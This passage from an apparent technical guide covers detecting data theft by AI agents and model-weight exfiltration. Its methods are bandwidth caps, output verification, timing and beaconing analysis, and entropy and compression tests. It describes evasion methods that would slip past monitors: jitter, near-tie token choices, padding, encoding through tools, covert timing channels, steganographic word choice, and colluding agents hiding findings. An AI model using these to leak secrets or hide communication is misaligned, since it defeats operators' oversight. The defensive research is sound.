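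Whether a cap is practical depends on what the model produces. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or 30 KB. A cap of 10 GB would serve about 330,000 such users, but only about 6,500 if each also received one 1.5 MB image. They therefore suggest generating images and speech on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

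Providers could also compress the text itself. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shrank replies to roughly a tenth of their size by using a second, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary. This would allow a much tighter cap. They also tried a far more extreme method, in which a large model inside the boundary answers only ten yes/no questions from a small model outside. Of the problems that the small model had failed but a larger model could solve, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The result is weaker than it sounds because the large model had the correct answers for reference, and on several benchmarks the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

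In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. If unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is stealing the model's weights, Anthropic's systems can block the traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish before being detected, even with much of the company's network compromised. It also reported that setting limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems. Any operator of agents would have to learn the same about its own systems. The announcement gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they would delay a theft.

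### Checking what the traffic carries

Later research aims to reduce the share of the traffic that a thief can use. This requires processing the full requests and replies, not just metadata. In Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues' method, a trusted server repeats a request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, and compares the tokens. A compromised server that hides data in its choice of words has to deviate from the expected reply. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the check leaves less than 0.5% of the traffic usable, which extends the theft of a 1 TB model at 1,000 GB a day from one day to more than 200. The paper gives the false positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

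Honest servers deviate too, because small numerical differences between machines can tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless replies, depending on the model. Their detector therefore adds up evidence across replies, as a CUSUM chart does across hours, and gives more weight to mismatches where the two tokens were not close. The evidence starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by

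1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often harmless replies contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The detector averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm at 200.

On harmless traffic the evidence does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. With an allowance for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is 1%, however long the detector runs. A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm. But as with conformal calibration, the 1% guarantee can fail if the traffic changes, for example because users' requests or the server software change.

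Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on four models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. When the thief didn't know the random seed, the detector caught every stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could restrict the deviations to near-ties and was much harder to detect. On one model, the detector caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every stream, after a median of 85 replies, but on another it caught none at 0.030 bits per token.

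In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

### Passwords and keys

At the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or a handful of long replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such leaks may be too slow for bulk theft but still let small secrets out.

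Bandwidth caps do not prevent thefts this small. The key is 44 characters long as text, and a 10 GB daily cap leaves room for more than 200 million such keys. For the agent that normally sends 500 KB an hour, an extra 44 bytes is less than a thousandth of a standard deviation, so even a perfectly set CUSUM chart would not detect it.

The size of a single message can still reveal that it contains a key if the tool is narrow enough. Attaching a key to a weather request increases its size from 114 to 158 bytes, a robust z-score of about 10 on the earlier baseline. But the harmless question about the Welsh village scored 11, so a threshold low enough to catch the key also flags that question. A coding agent's messages range from a few bytes to hundreds of kilobytes, so 44 extra bytes make no measurable difference.

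## Message timing

An agent could leak a key by timing messages it would have sent anyway, without adding any bytes to its traffic. Timing can also reveal simpler problems, such as malware that contacts its operator every minute or a code reviewer that approves long changes in two seconds. A monitor can look for all of these in one sender's messages, but it needs other methods to detect several agents acting at the same moment.

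### Intervals, burstiness and periodicity

The inter-message interval is the time between two consecutive messages from the same sender. In the weather task, the worker sends messages at 10:00:02.1 and 10:00:04.0, an interval of 1.9 seconds. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses the mean and standard deviation of such intervals to look for infected machines, since a low standard deviation suggests that the sender transmits at regular intervals.

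Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV), which makes fast and slow senders comparable. It is 0 for a perfectly regular sender, about 1 for a sender that follows the Poisson model and above 1 for bursty traffic. Some researchers rescale it to a burstiness index that runs from −1 to 1:

B = (CV − 1) / (CV + 1)

Traffic is periodic if its pattern repeats after a fixed time, and periodic traffic can also be bursty. For example, an agent might wake every hour and send 20 messages two seconds apart. Nineteen of every 20 intervals then last 2 seconds and the other lasts 3,562 seconds, so the CV is 4.3 and B is 0.62. Those values indicate strong bursts but don't show the hourly schedule, so the monitor needs a separate test for periodicity.

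### How defenders find beaconing

Malware often contacts its operator's server for instructions. Defenders call this beaconing when it happens at regular intervals.

One way to find it is autocorrelation, which compares the traffic with a delayed copy of itself. The monitor divides time into short slots, counts the messages x in each, and computes for every delay of k slots

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

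where m is the mean count. If a program sends one message a minute and the slots last ten seconds, the counts are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on. At a delay of six slots the copy lines up with the original and r is close to 1. At delays of one to five slots it is about −0.2.

Spectral analysis looks for the same rhythm by splitting the counts into waves of different frequencies and measuring how much of the variation each accounts for. A message a minute produces a peak at one cycle per 60 seconds. *Characterising Dependency in Computer Networks using Spectral Coherence* (2017) found a peak at around 57 seconds in a real network. Beaconing was a possible cause, but earlier research had found the same rhythm in machines connecting to Dropbox, and the paper notes that most beaconing is harmless.

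Malware authors often add jitter, a random change to each wait. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) points out that this weakens the rhythm without removing it, and recommends examining the whole distribution of intervals. If each wait is a random time between 54 and 66 seconds, the CV is only 0.06. Jitter degrades autocorrelation more because the timing errors add up, so after ten waits the message is typically 11 seconds off schedule.

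*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) compared the histogram of intervals between a machine's connections with that of a perfectly regular sender, allowing for some outliers. Detecting completely random timing remained an open problem, though attackers rarely used it then.

### Why agents set off beacon detectors

Many harmless agents run on schedules. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke each agent every 20 minutes to read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and got about 400 sessions per agent in a week. Polling also produces regular traffic. An agent that checks every 30 seconds whether a long job has finished sends small, evenly spaced messages to one server, as a beacon does.

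*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation (CV) of the intervals between posts to judge whether agents on Moltbook act on their own. It treats a CV below 0.5 as evidence that an agent is following its own schedule and a CV above 1 as evidence that a person is prompting it. But *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular intervals, with CVs above 0.7. The two papers studied different agents, and *The Moltbook Illusion* counted only posts, leaving out comments that other agents may have triggered. An agent's timing can look more or less regular depending on which of its messages the monitor counts.

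A better test for a known schedule is to fold the timeline, so that each message is placed by its time within the cycle. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) does this with a four-hour cycle and measures whether the messages cluster at one point, which works even when each wake-up triggers a burst. The paper also uses simulations to estimate how strong a rhythm must be for the test to detect it, because a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence that there is no rhythm.

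Thresholds from malware research don't transfer well to agents. *Whetstones* (2026) studied events on computers rather than messages, and found that all 15 malware processes had a CV below 1.5. So did one of the 15 harmless processes, which was probably running an administrator's script. A threshold of 1.5 would also flag a Poisson sender and most agents that run on a timer.

Detectors can also miss regular traffic. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) simulated 11 kinds of traffic, including agents that use the Model Context Protocol, and scored them with RITA, a tool that rates the regularity of connections from 0 to 1. All the agents scored 0, which Sohail attributes mainly to the irregular delays of language models. But one of the simulated agent systems sent requests at a steady machine pace and still scored 0. The simulated malware also scored 0, because its 60-second runs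 produced fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to rate. The experiment therefore can't settle how RITA would score real agents. The faster malware sent about ten requests a second, so many requests probably shared a connection, and a sensor that records only connections would miss the timing of individual requests.

Agent operators can avoid many false alarms by listing the schedules and polling loops they set up, then looking for regular traffic that doesn't match any of them.

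### Sending bits through delays

In a covert timing channel, the sender passes information through the times of its messages, so their contents can be harmless. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built one between two American universities (*IP Covert Timing Channels*, 2004). In each 0.06-second slot, they sent a packet (a unit of network traffic) for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The channel carried 16.7 bits a second with about 98% of characters correct, fast enough to send a 256-bit key in 15 seconds.

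Agents send messages far less often, so a channel between them would be slower. Suppose an agent waits 2 seconds before a message to send a 0 and 4 seconds to send a 1, and the receiver reads anything over 3 seconds as a 1. Random delays on the way cause a share e of the bits to arrive wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely for both bits, the capacity, meaning the most information that each message can reliably carry, is

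C = 1 + e·log₂ e + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

With bell-shaped noise and an average wait of 3 seconds, this gives:

| Standard deviation of noise | Bits received wrong | Capacity per message | Messages for a 256-bit key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 1 bit | 256 | 13 minutes |
| 0.78 s | 10% | 0.53 bits | about 480 | 24 minutes |
| 1.9 s | 30% | 0.12 bits | about 2,160 | 1.8 hours |

These are minimums, since practical error correction needs extra messages. The sender could go slightly faster by using the short wait more often, or reduce errors by moving the two waits further apart. Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) proposed a detection method that treats traffic close to the channel's capacity as suspicious, because someone who wants to send data quickly will choose a mix of delays near the optimum, although a patient sender would not need to come near capacity.

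### Testing for variance that stays too constant

Cabuk and colleagues noticed that the spread of normal intervals changes over time, while a program that uses the same code throughout keeps it nearly constant. Their regularity test divides the traffic into windows, calculates the standard deviation σ of the intervals in each, and compares every pair of windows:

regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ over all pairs with i < j

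Suppose an honest agent has standard deviations of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 seconds in three windows. The three relative differences are 3, 1 and 0.5, and their standard deviation is 1.3. An agent using the two-delay code might have standard deviations of 1.20, 1.30 and 1.25 seconds. The same calculation then gives 0.025, and a value this low is suspicious.

On samples of 2,000 packets in windows of 100, the covert channel scored 4.6 on average and normal traffic scored between 16 and 62, depending on the application. The test detected every simple channel without a false alarm, but it was tried on only about ten samples of each type of traffic. It failed when the sender switched between several slot lengths or mixed in stretches of normal timing. A second test by the same researchers sorts the intervals and counts near-identical neighbours. It still worked when the sender switched slot lengths,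 but it missed at least 87% of samples when half the timing came from normal traffic.

### Testing whether the next interval is predictable

The intervals between an agent's normal messages tend to depend on the intervals before them. An agent editing a file may send a run of quick messages, then a run of slow ones while it tests the program. Encrypted data has no such dependence, so delays used to encode it come in a more random order than normal ones.

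*Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) uses conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next interval between messages when the previous ones are known. Suppose a monitor sorts intervals into equal numbers of short (S) and long (L) and counts 80 successive pairs. In an honest agent's traffic, it finds 30 SS, 30 LL, 10 SL and 10 LS. The entropy of a pair is 1.81 bits and the entropy of a single interval is 1 bit, so the conditional entropy is 0.81 bits. If the order of intervals carries encrypted bits, each pair appears about 20 times, so the entropy of a pair is about 2 bits and the conditional entropy is about 1 bit.

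Longer patterns capture more of the memory but cause a problem in small samples. If a pattern occurs only once, whatever follows it looks perfectly predictable. The corrected version adds a penalty:

corrected conditional entropy = conditional entropy + (share of patterns that occur once × entropy of a single interval)

If the conditional entropy for patterns of five is 0.6 bits and 30% of them occur only once, the corrected value is 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 bits. The program calculates this for several pattern lengths and keeps the lowest result.

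Gianvecchio and Wang sorted intervals into five equally likely bins, for which the maximum is 2.32 bits. Normal web traffic averaged 1.96 and two of the covert channels about 2.22. They also tried plain entropy with 65,536 bins, which ignores the order but detects small changes in the distribution, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the detection rates were:

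| Test | Packet or silence | Replayed delays | Small added delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy, 65,536 bins | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The replay channel sends a 1 or a 0 by picking a long or short delay from a recording of real traffic, so its delays match the distribution of real traffic but not the order. The last channel adds up to 20 milliseconds to the gaps between keystrokes, which preserves most of the order but slightly distorts the distribution. Together, the two entropy tests caught all three channels. The regularity test struggled because normal traffic varied so much. A single very quiet window makes one of its ratios enormous, and the covert sample then looks normal. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) still uses these four measures as its features for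 timing channels.

These tests need a lot of traffic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. A monitor would have to combine many sessions with different tasks to match Gianvecchio and Wang's samples of 2,000 intervals. By then, the two-delay channel with 10% errors could have carried about 1,060 bits, or four keys.

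### What determines an agent's delays

Neither classic test takes account of why an agent is slow. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a simple model:

delay = time to first token + output tokens / generation speed + tool time

Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex takes 3.1 seconds to produce its first token and has a median speed of 61.3 tokens a second. The median step in their data, across both products, produced 214 tokens. A step of that length would take Codex about 6.6 seconds without tools, and each additional 100 tokens would add 1.6 seconds.

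The first two terms depend on the server. Servers generate tokens for many users' requests in one batch, so other users' requests can slow an agent down. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) notes that requests arrive in sudden spikes. Servers also store the processed conversation history to save time, but may discard it while a person is reading or typing, which makes the next step slower.

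Tool call durations vary the most, from milliseconds to hours. In the TraceLab data, only 4% of calls took more than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of all tool time. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports a median gap between requests of nearly zero for agents, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people, because the software sends the next request as soon as it has processed the last response and any tool has finished. Failed calls and retries add delays, so *AgentLens* (2026) measures these delays separately from other tool time.

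### Subtracting the explained delay

With the platform's log, a monitor can calculate how long each message should have taken and test only the remainder. It first fits the model above to clean traffic, separately for each language model and product, because agents differ in pace. The token count must include the model's hidden reasoning. In the following made-up example, the fit gives the Codex figures, and compromised software around the model holds back some messages by 2 seconds:

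| Message | Output tokens | Tool time (s) | Expected interval (s) | Actual interval (s) | Remainder (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 610 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 210 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 340 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 150 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The actual intervals show no obvious pattern, but the remainders fall into two groups that encode 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. With more messages, the monitor can apply the entropy tests to the remainders.

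Real remainders would be much noisier. Zhu and colleagues found that generation speed had a coefficient of variation of more than 50%. If speed varies that much within a single model, the time to write 214 tokens has roughly 1.7 seconds of unexplained variation, nearly as much as the hidden delay. A model provider can reduce this by including server load in the fit, but its customers usually lack that information. The noise also hampers an outside receiver, who faces far more variation than the monitor because they can't see the token counts or tool times.

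The subtraction can also remove the signal. A language model can delay a message only by writing more tokens or calling a tool that waits, such as the command `sleep 2`, and both delays would count as explained. The monitor should therefore also test the token counts and tool times for unusual patterns, especially for tools whose duration the agent can choose.

### No recorded cases between language-model agents

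As of October 2026, no published test appears to have found language-model agents communicating through timing, or measured how well a detector would catch such communication. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists the intervals between calls as a remaining covert channel but doesn't test it. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a collusion detector whose features include the entropy and periodicity of intervals, but labels its results as placeholders until the experiment is run.

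*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) comes closest to a test. Metere wrote a program that hid bits in the gaps between an agent's outgoing messages and measured how many a receiver could recover. Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it. The experiment measured how well these methods blocked the channel, but not how often a monitor would detect it from timing. The delays also came from a program built for the purpose rather than from a language model.

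In *Despite Instructions* (2026), however, several pairs of agents learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding by hiding it in their written work updates, even though a monitor read every message. An agent that can write its own text has little need for a timing channel that carries at most a bit per message.

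## Entropy and compression tests for encoded payloads

An agent that can write its own text can put stolen data in a message. If it encrypts or encodes the data first, a search for known passwords or phrases won't find it, but the characters usually become harder to predict. A program can measure this unpredictability if it can read the message without transport encryption. The measurement detects encoding rather than theft, so if the agent in the weather task pasted the 3,000-byte configuration file as plain text, the entropy of its request would hardly change.

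### Computing entropy

Shannon entropy, which Gianvecchio and Wang applied to time intervals, is the average information per symbol in bits:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

For text, p is the share of the string that each different character makes up. In "Havana", the letter a makes up half of the string and H, v and n a sixth each, so

H = ½ × 1 + 3 × (1/6 × 2.585) = 1.79 bits

A string that repeats one character scores 0. The maximum for bytes is 8, when all 256 possible values are equally common.

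The 114-byte weather request has an entropy of 4.45 bits. The request is in JSON, a text format that can't hold arbitrary bytes, so an agent attaching a 256-bit key would probably write it in base64, which represents any data with 64 characters (letters, digits, + and /). The key then takes up 44 characters and raises the entropy of the request to about 5.2 bits. The harmless question about the Welsh village has an entropy of 4.5 bits, so entropy distinguishes it from the request with the key. When the monitor measured only size, the harmless question looked even more suspicious than the key.

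### Compression ratio

Entropy ignores the order of the characters. If a message lists all 256 byte values in order and repeats the list ten times, its entropy is 8 bits, although anyone could predict the next byte. A compression program such as gzip notices the repetition and shrinks the message to about an eighth of its size. The compression ratio is

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

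Multiplying it by 8 gives bits per byte, which makes it roughly comparable with entropy.

There is also a theoretical reason to use compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, proves that if someone hides a payload P in a text M₁ of the same meaning, the resulting text M₂ satisfies

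K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length. In other words, the payload has to make the text more complex by nearly its own complexity. Nobody can compute K exactly, so compressed size serves as a practical substitute. It is a crude one, since gzip knows nothing about language and will probably miss a payload hidden in fluent prose.

Compression also works poorly on short messages, because gzip adds at least 18 bytes and there is little text to find repetition in. A monitor can avoid this by giving the compressor a sample of normal messages first. A new weather request then adds little more than the city's name to the compressed size, but a random 256-bit key still adds about 32 bytes, however good the compressor is.

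### Typical values

The ranges for text, JSON and code in this table are rough guides for messages of several kilobytes:

| Data | Entropy (bits per byte) | Size after gzip |
|---|---|---|
| Random data in hexadecimal | 4.0 | 50–60% |
| English text | 4.1–4.6 | 35–50% |
| JSON | 4.4–5.5 | 10–30% |
| Source code | 4.5–5.4 | 20–35% |
| Random or encrypted data in base64 | 6.0 | 75–77% |
| Compressed files (ZIP, gzip) | 7.9–8.0 | about 100% |
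| Encrypted data | 8.0 | about 100% |

Base64 text can't exceed 6 bits of entropy per character, because log₂ 64 = 6. A threshold just below 8 bits, which people use for files on disk, would therefore never flag a Base64-encoded key in a JSON message. Base64 made from readable text scores even lower. In Veracode's *Using Entropy to Identify Obfuscated Malicious Code*, encoding a paragraph of filler text raises its entropy from about 4.18 bits to 5.32, which is within the normal range for JSON.

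Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters and can't exceed 4 bits, so an encrypted file in this notation has a lower entropy than ordinary English.

### Why short messages score too low

A short message cannot contain every symbol its source might produce, so its measured entropy is usually too low. In 256 truly random bytes, about 94 of the 256 possible values never appear and others appear several times. Contreras Rodríguez, Madarro-Capó and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting an Effective Entropy Estimator for Short Sequences of Bits and Bytes*, measured this on 1,000 random samples of each length, with the plain formula and 17 alternatives. Three of the methods gave these averages, where the true value is always 8:

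| Random bytes | Plain formula | Miller–Madow | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 7.94 |
| 64 | 5.77 | 6.40 | 7.99 |
| 256 | 7.18 | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| 1,024 | 7.81 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 4,096 | 7.96 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The Miller–Madow correction adds a term that shrinks as the message gets longer:

corrected H = H + (m − 1) / (2n·ln 2)

Here n is the number of bytes and m is the number of different values among them. For 256 random bytes with 162 different values, the correction is 161 / 354.9, or 0.45 bits, which raises the estimate from 7.18 to 7.63 bits.

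The James–Stein estimator scores nearly perfectly in the table because it mixes the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution, which it weights more heavily when it has less data. It rates "New York" at the full 8 bits because the eight characters are all different, as eight random bytes usually are. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* (Sosa-Gómez, 2026) points out that a program that always returned "8 bits" would make no errors on random data, so a good score there doesn't show that a method can tell random data from other data.

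No correction helps with very short strings. The plain formula always gives eight different characters a score of 3 bits, whether they spell the name of a city or form part of a key. Sosa-Gómez found that with 16 bytes or fewer, no threshold on either of the two statistics he compared produced a false positive rate of exactly 5%, because only a few different scores are possible.

More simply, a monitor can leave the entropy uncorrected and compare each message only with harmless messages of similar length. A 44-character base64 key by itself scores about 4.9 bits, well below the theoretical 6 but well above the 3.8 of the 58-letter village name. The conformal calibration described earlier also works here, but each length band needs its own set of harmless messages.

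### Finding a block inside a long message

An entropy test on a whole message can miss a short encoded payload if the message is long. Suppose an agent writes a 20,000-character report in English that includes 400 characters of base64. The base64 makes up 2% of the text and raises the report's entropy only from about 4.3 to 4.4 bits per character, which is still ordinary for English.

A sliding window avoids this dilution. The program calculates the entropy of characters 1 to 256, then of characters 65 to 320, and so on in steps of 64, and keeps the highest value. Most windows of the report contain only English and score a little over 4 bits, but at least two lie entirely inside the block and score about 5.8. An analyst can also use the position of the highest-scoring window to decide where to look.

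Malware analysts use similar blocks to find programs whose authors have compressed or encrypted the code to hide it from scanners. In 256-byte blocks, ordinary Windows programs average about 5.1 bits of entropy per byte, compressed ones 6.8 and encrypted ones almost 7.2, close to the 7.18 in the table above.

The best window length depends on the payload. A 44-character key fills only a sixth of a 256-character window, so the monitor needs shorter windows for keys, and short windows produce noisier scores. It can run several lengths at once, but this causes more false alarms. Even with a single length, the report has 309 windows. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of harmless reports of that length would trigger at least one. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it is safer to set the threshold from the highest window score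 in each of many harmless messages.

The egress monitor that Metere designed for agents combines an entropy measurement with a search for blocks of base64 or hexadecimal and a check for text that won't compress. It counts every base64 block against the destination's budget, at up to 6 bits per character, so a 44-character key would use at most 264 bits. The budget refills at a fixed rate. Once it is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This allows an occasional identifier through while limiting how much an agent can send by splitting a file into many small blocks.

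### Harmless data that looks random

Agents legitimately send many kinds of data that look random, including screenshots, ZIP archives, login tokens and the hashes that identify versions of a file. Some of these can't be told apart from stolen data by their bytes alone. For example, a SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, so in base64 it is 44 characters that look exactly like a 256-bit encryption key.

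Compressed files are hard to distinguish from encrypted data by entropy. Compression shrinks a file by removing the patterns that would make the next byte predictable, and what remains is close to random. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) calculated the entropy of 2,048-byte fragments of common file types. The ranges for ZIP, RAR, JPEG and MP3 all overlapped with the range for encrypted data, and only PNG images had clearly different entropy.

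More sensitive tests can find some of the structure that compression leaves behind. The chi-square test compares how often each byte value occurs, N, with how often it would occur in uniform data, E:

χ² = Σ (N − E)² / E

In an 8,192-byte fragment of uniformly random data, the expected count E is 32 for each of the 256 byte values. Entropy also summarises the byte counts, but the chi-square test has a standard scale for judging whether a deviation is larger than chance would produce. De Gaspari and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the full set of byte frequencies. It identified the type of data with about 82% accuracy for 512-byte fragments and 92% for 8 KB fragments. Even at 92% accuracy, a monitor that checked thousands of attachments a day would make hundreds of mistakes.

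For agents, knowing which tool and argument the data belongs to is usually more useful. The file argument of an upload tool will consist almost entirely of base64, but 400 characters of it should never appear in the location argument of `get_weather`. Separate baselines for each argument make base64 in a location easy to detect, but uploads remain a good place to hide a payload. A monitor can check whether an uploaded file that is supposed to be a ZIP opens, or whether a hash matches a known file, though these checks go beyond metadata.

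The test is useless on end-to-end encrypted traffic, since everything looks random. Web servers and clients also often compress what they send, so a gateway has to decrypt and decompress the traffic before measuring it.

### Unusually low entropy

A payload can also lower the entropy of a message. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 encrypted bytes followed by 3,000 copies of the letter A. The message has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per byte, which is lower than that of normal text, so a monitor that flags only high values would miss it. The makers of the Zeus malware used this kind of padding against entropy checks.

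A sliding window would still find the encrypted part, unless the agent put three As after every encrypted byte. Each 256-character window would then score only about 2.3 bits. The monitor can catch this by also setting a lower threshold, or by checking the compressed size, which can't fall much below 1,000 bytes however the agent arranges the padding. Low entropy also has harmless causes, such as tables full of zeros and tools that return long rows of dashes.

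Some encodings don't change the entropy of a text. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, so the frequencies belong to different letters but stay the same. Writing a text backwards also keeps the frequencies. A compressor primed with normal English would compress both kinds of text poorly, because they no longer contain familiar words.

### Results from DNS and ransomware

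The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Malware can misuse it by encoding stolen data in the name it asks for, so that the query carries the data to a server the attacker controls. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a test with a week of real DNS logs, into which the researchers inserted the traffic of four programs. A published detector based on the entropy of the names caught two of them:

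| Program | Use | Shift in average entropy | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dns2tcp | file transfer | 1.68 | yes |
| Iodine | web browsing | 1.67 | yes |
| FrameworkPOS | theft of card numbers | 0.10 | no |
| Backdoor.Win32.Denis | remote control | 0.02 | no |

The detector found the two general-purpose tunnels but missed both pieces of malware. The paper's own method found all four. Four programs are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that averaging over many messages is a poor way to detect data theft when little data is sent.

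Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, and many detectors look for programs that suddenly write high-entropy files. Davies, Macfarlane and Buchanan (2022), in *Comparison of Entropy Calculation Methods for Ransomware Encrypted File Identification*, tested 11 statistics on 270,000 files, with 5,000 files of each type and 12 strains of ransomware. Recall in the table is the share of encrypted files that the test flagged, and precision is the share of flagged files that were really encrypted:

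| Test | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy above 7.95 | 75% | 86% | 50% |
| Chi-square | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Frequencies of overlapping bit patterns | 93% | 73% | 97% |

The entropy test never flagged a JSON or plain text file, but it flagged every ZIP and gzip file, about half of the JPEG images and two thirds of the PNG images. Its recall also varied by ransomware strain, and it caught only 45% of the encrypted files for HelloKitty and NetWalker.

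Precision would be lower where encrypted files are rarer, because ransomware had encrypted more than a fifth of the files tested. The entropy test flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless files. At that rate, if ransomware had encrypted one file in a thousand, only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

*Effective Ransomware Detection Using Entropy Estimation of Files for Cloud Services* concludes that each file format needs its own reference value. It also found that averaging over 100 files made an infection hard to recognise when 50 or fewer were infected, because the uninfected files diluted the average, as happened in the 20,000-character report.

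### Tests on the output of language models

The closest published test for agents appears to be in *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which had language models encode secrets in nine ways, including hexadecimal, a keyed letter shift and acrostics, then tried to distinguish the results from ordinary output. A classifier with six simple features (length, character entropy, and the shares of letters, digits, capitals and special characters) reached an AUROC of 0.816 on encodings it had not seen in training, which is clearly better than chance but far too low to detect rare events reliably. A detector that uses the model's internal activity reached 0.997 on the same samples, but the operator needs access to that activity.

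In a second experiment, the researchers hid instructions in text to make models encode credentials in eight ways, including base64, ROT13 and reversed text. They compared the output with 1,050 harmless responses. The best simple statistic for telling the two apart was the share of digits, with an AUROC of 0.874. This makes sense because hexadecimal and numeric character codes contain many digits but don't necessarily have high entropy. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, reached only 0.518, barely better than chance.

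The harmless responses came from general collections of questions and instructions, which probably contain few images, tokens or hashes. A coding agent's normal messages contain many, so the same statistics would likely do worse on them. Revankar and colleagues had a related problem with their internal detector, which for one model flagged 18.8% of harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining base64 to a user. The rate fell below 5% after they added 200 such tasks to the calibration data. A monitor that relies on entropy should also include legitimate base64 in its baseline.

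An agent can also have a tool, such as a code interpreter, encode the secret. The agent was supposed to do this in 43 of the 81 attacks in Revankar and colleagues' agent tests. The agent's own message would then contain the secret in plain text and a few lines of ordinary code, neither of which raises the entropy much. Since the platform's log may not record what the script sends out, the monitor would have to measure entropy at a gateway that decrypts the script's traffic.

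## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

An agent can hide a payload in its choice of words instead of encoding it in base64. Suppose two agents agree that "big", "start" and "quick" stand for 0, while "large", "begin" and "fast" stand for 1. "The large test will start after a quick check" then carries the bits 100, and "The big test will begin after a fast check" carries 011. The sentences have character entropies of 3.77 and 3.79 bits, so neither would stand out in an entropy test.

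Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The original text is called the covertext, and the version that carries the hidden message is called the stegotext.

### Perplexity

If the letters look normal, a monitor can still measure how surprising the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surprise of the token that follows is −log₂ of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4,096 has 12. Perplexity is based on the average surprise over all T tokens of a message:

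H = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

perplexity = 2^H

For example, a ten-token sentence with an average surprise of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. If the agent replaces a 2-bit token with a 12-bit one, the average rises to 4 bits and the perplexity doubles to 16.

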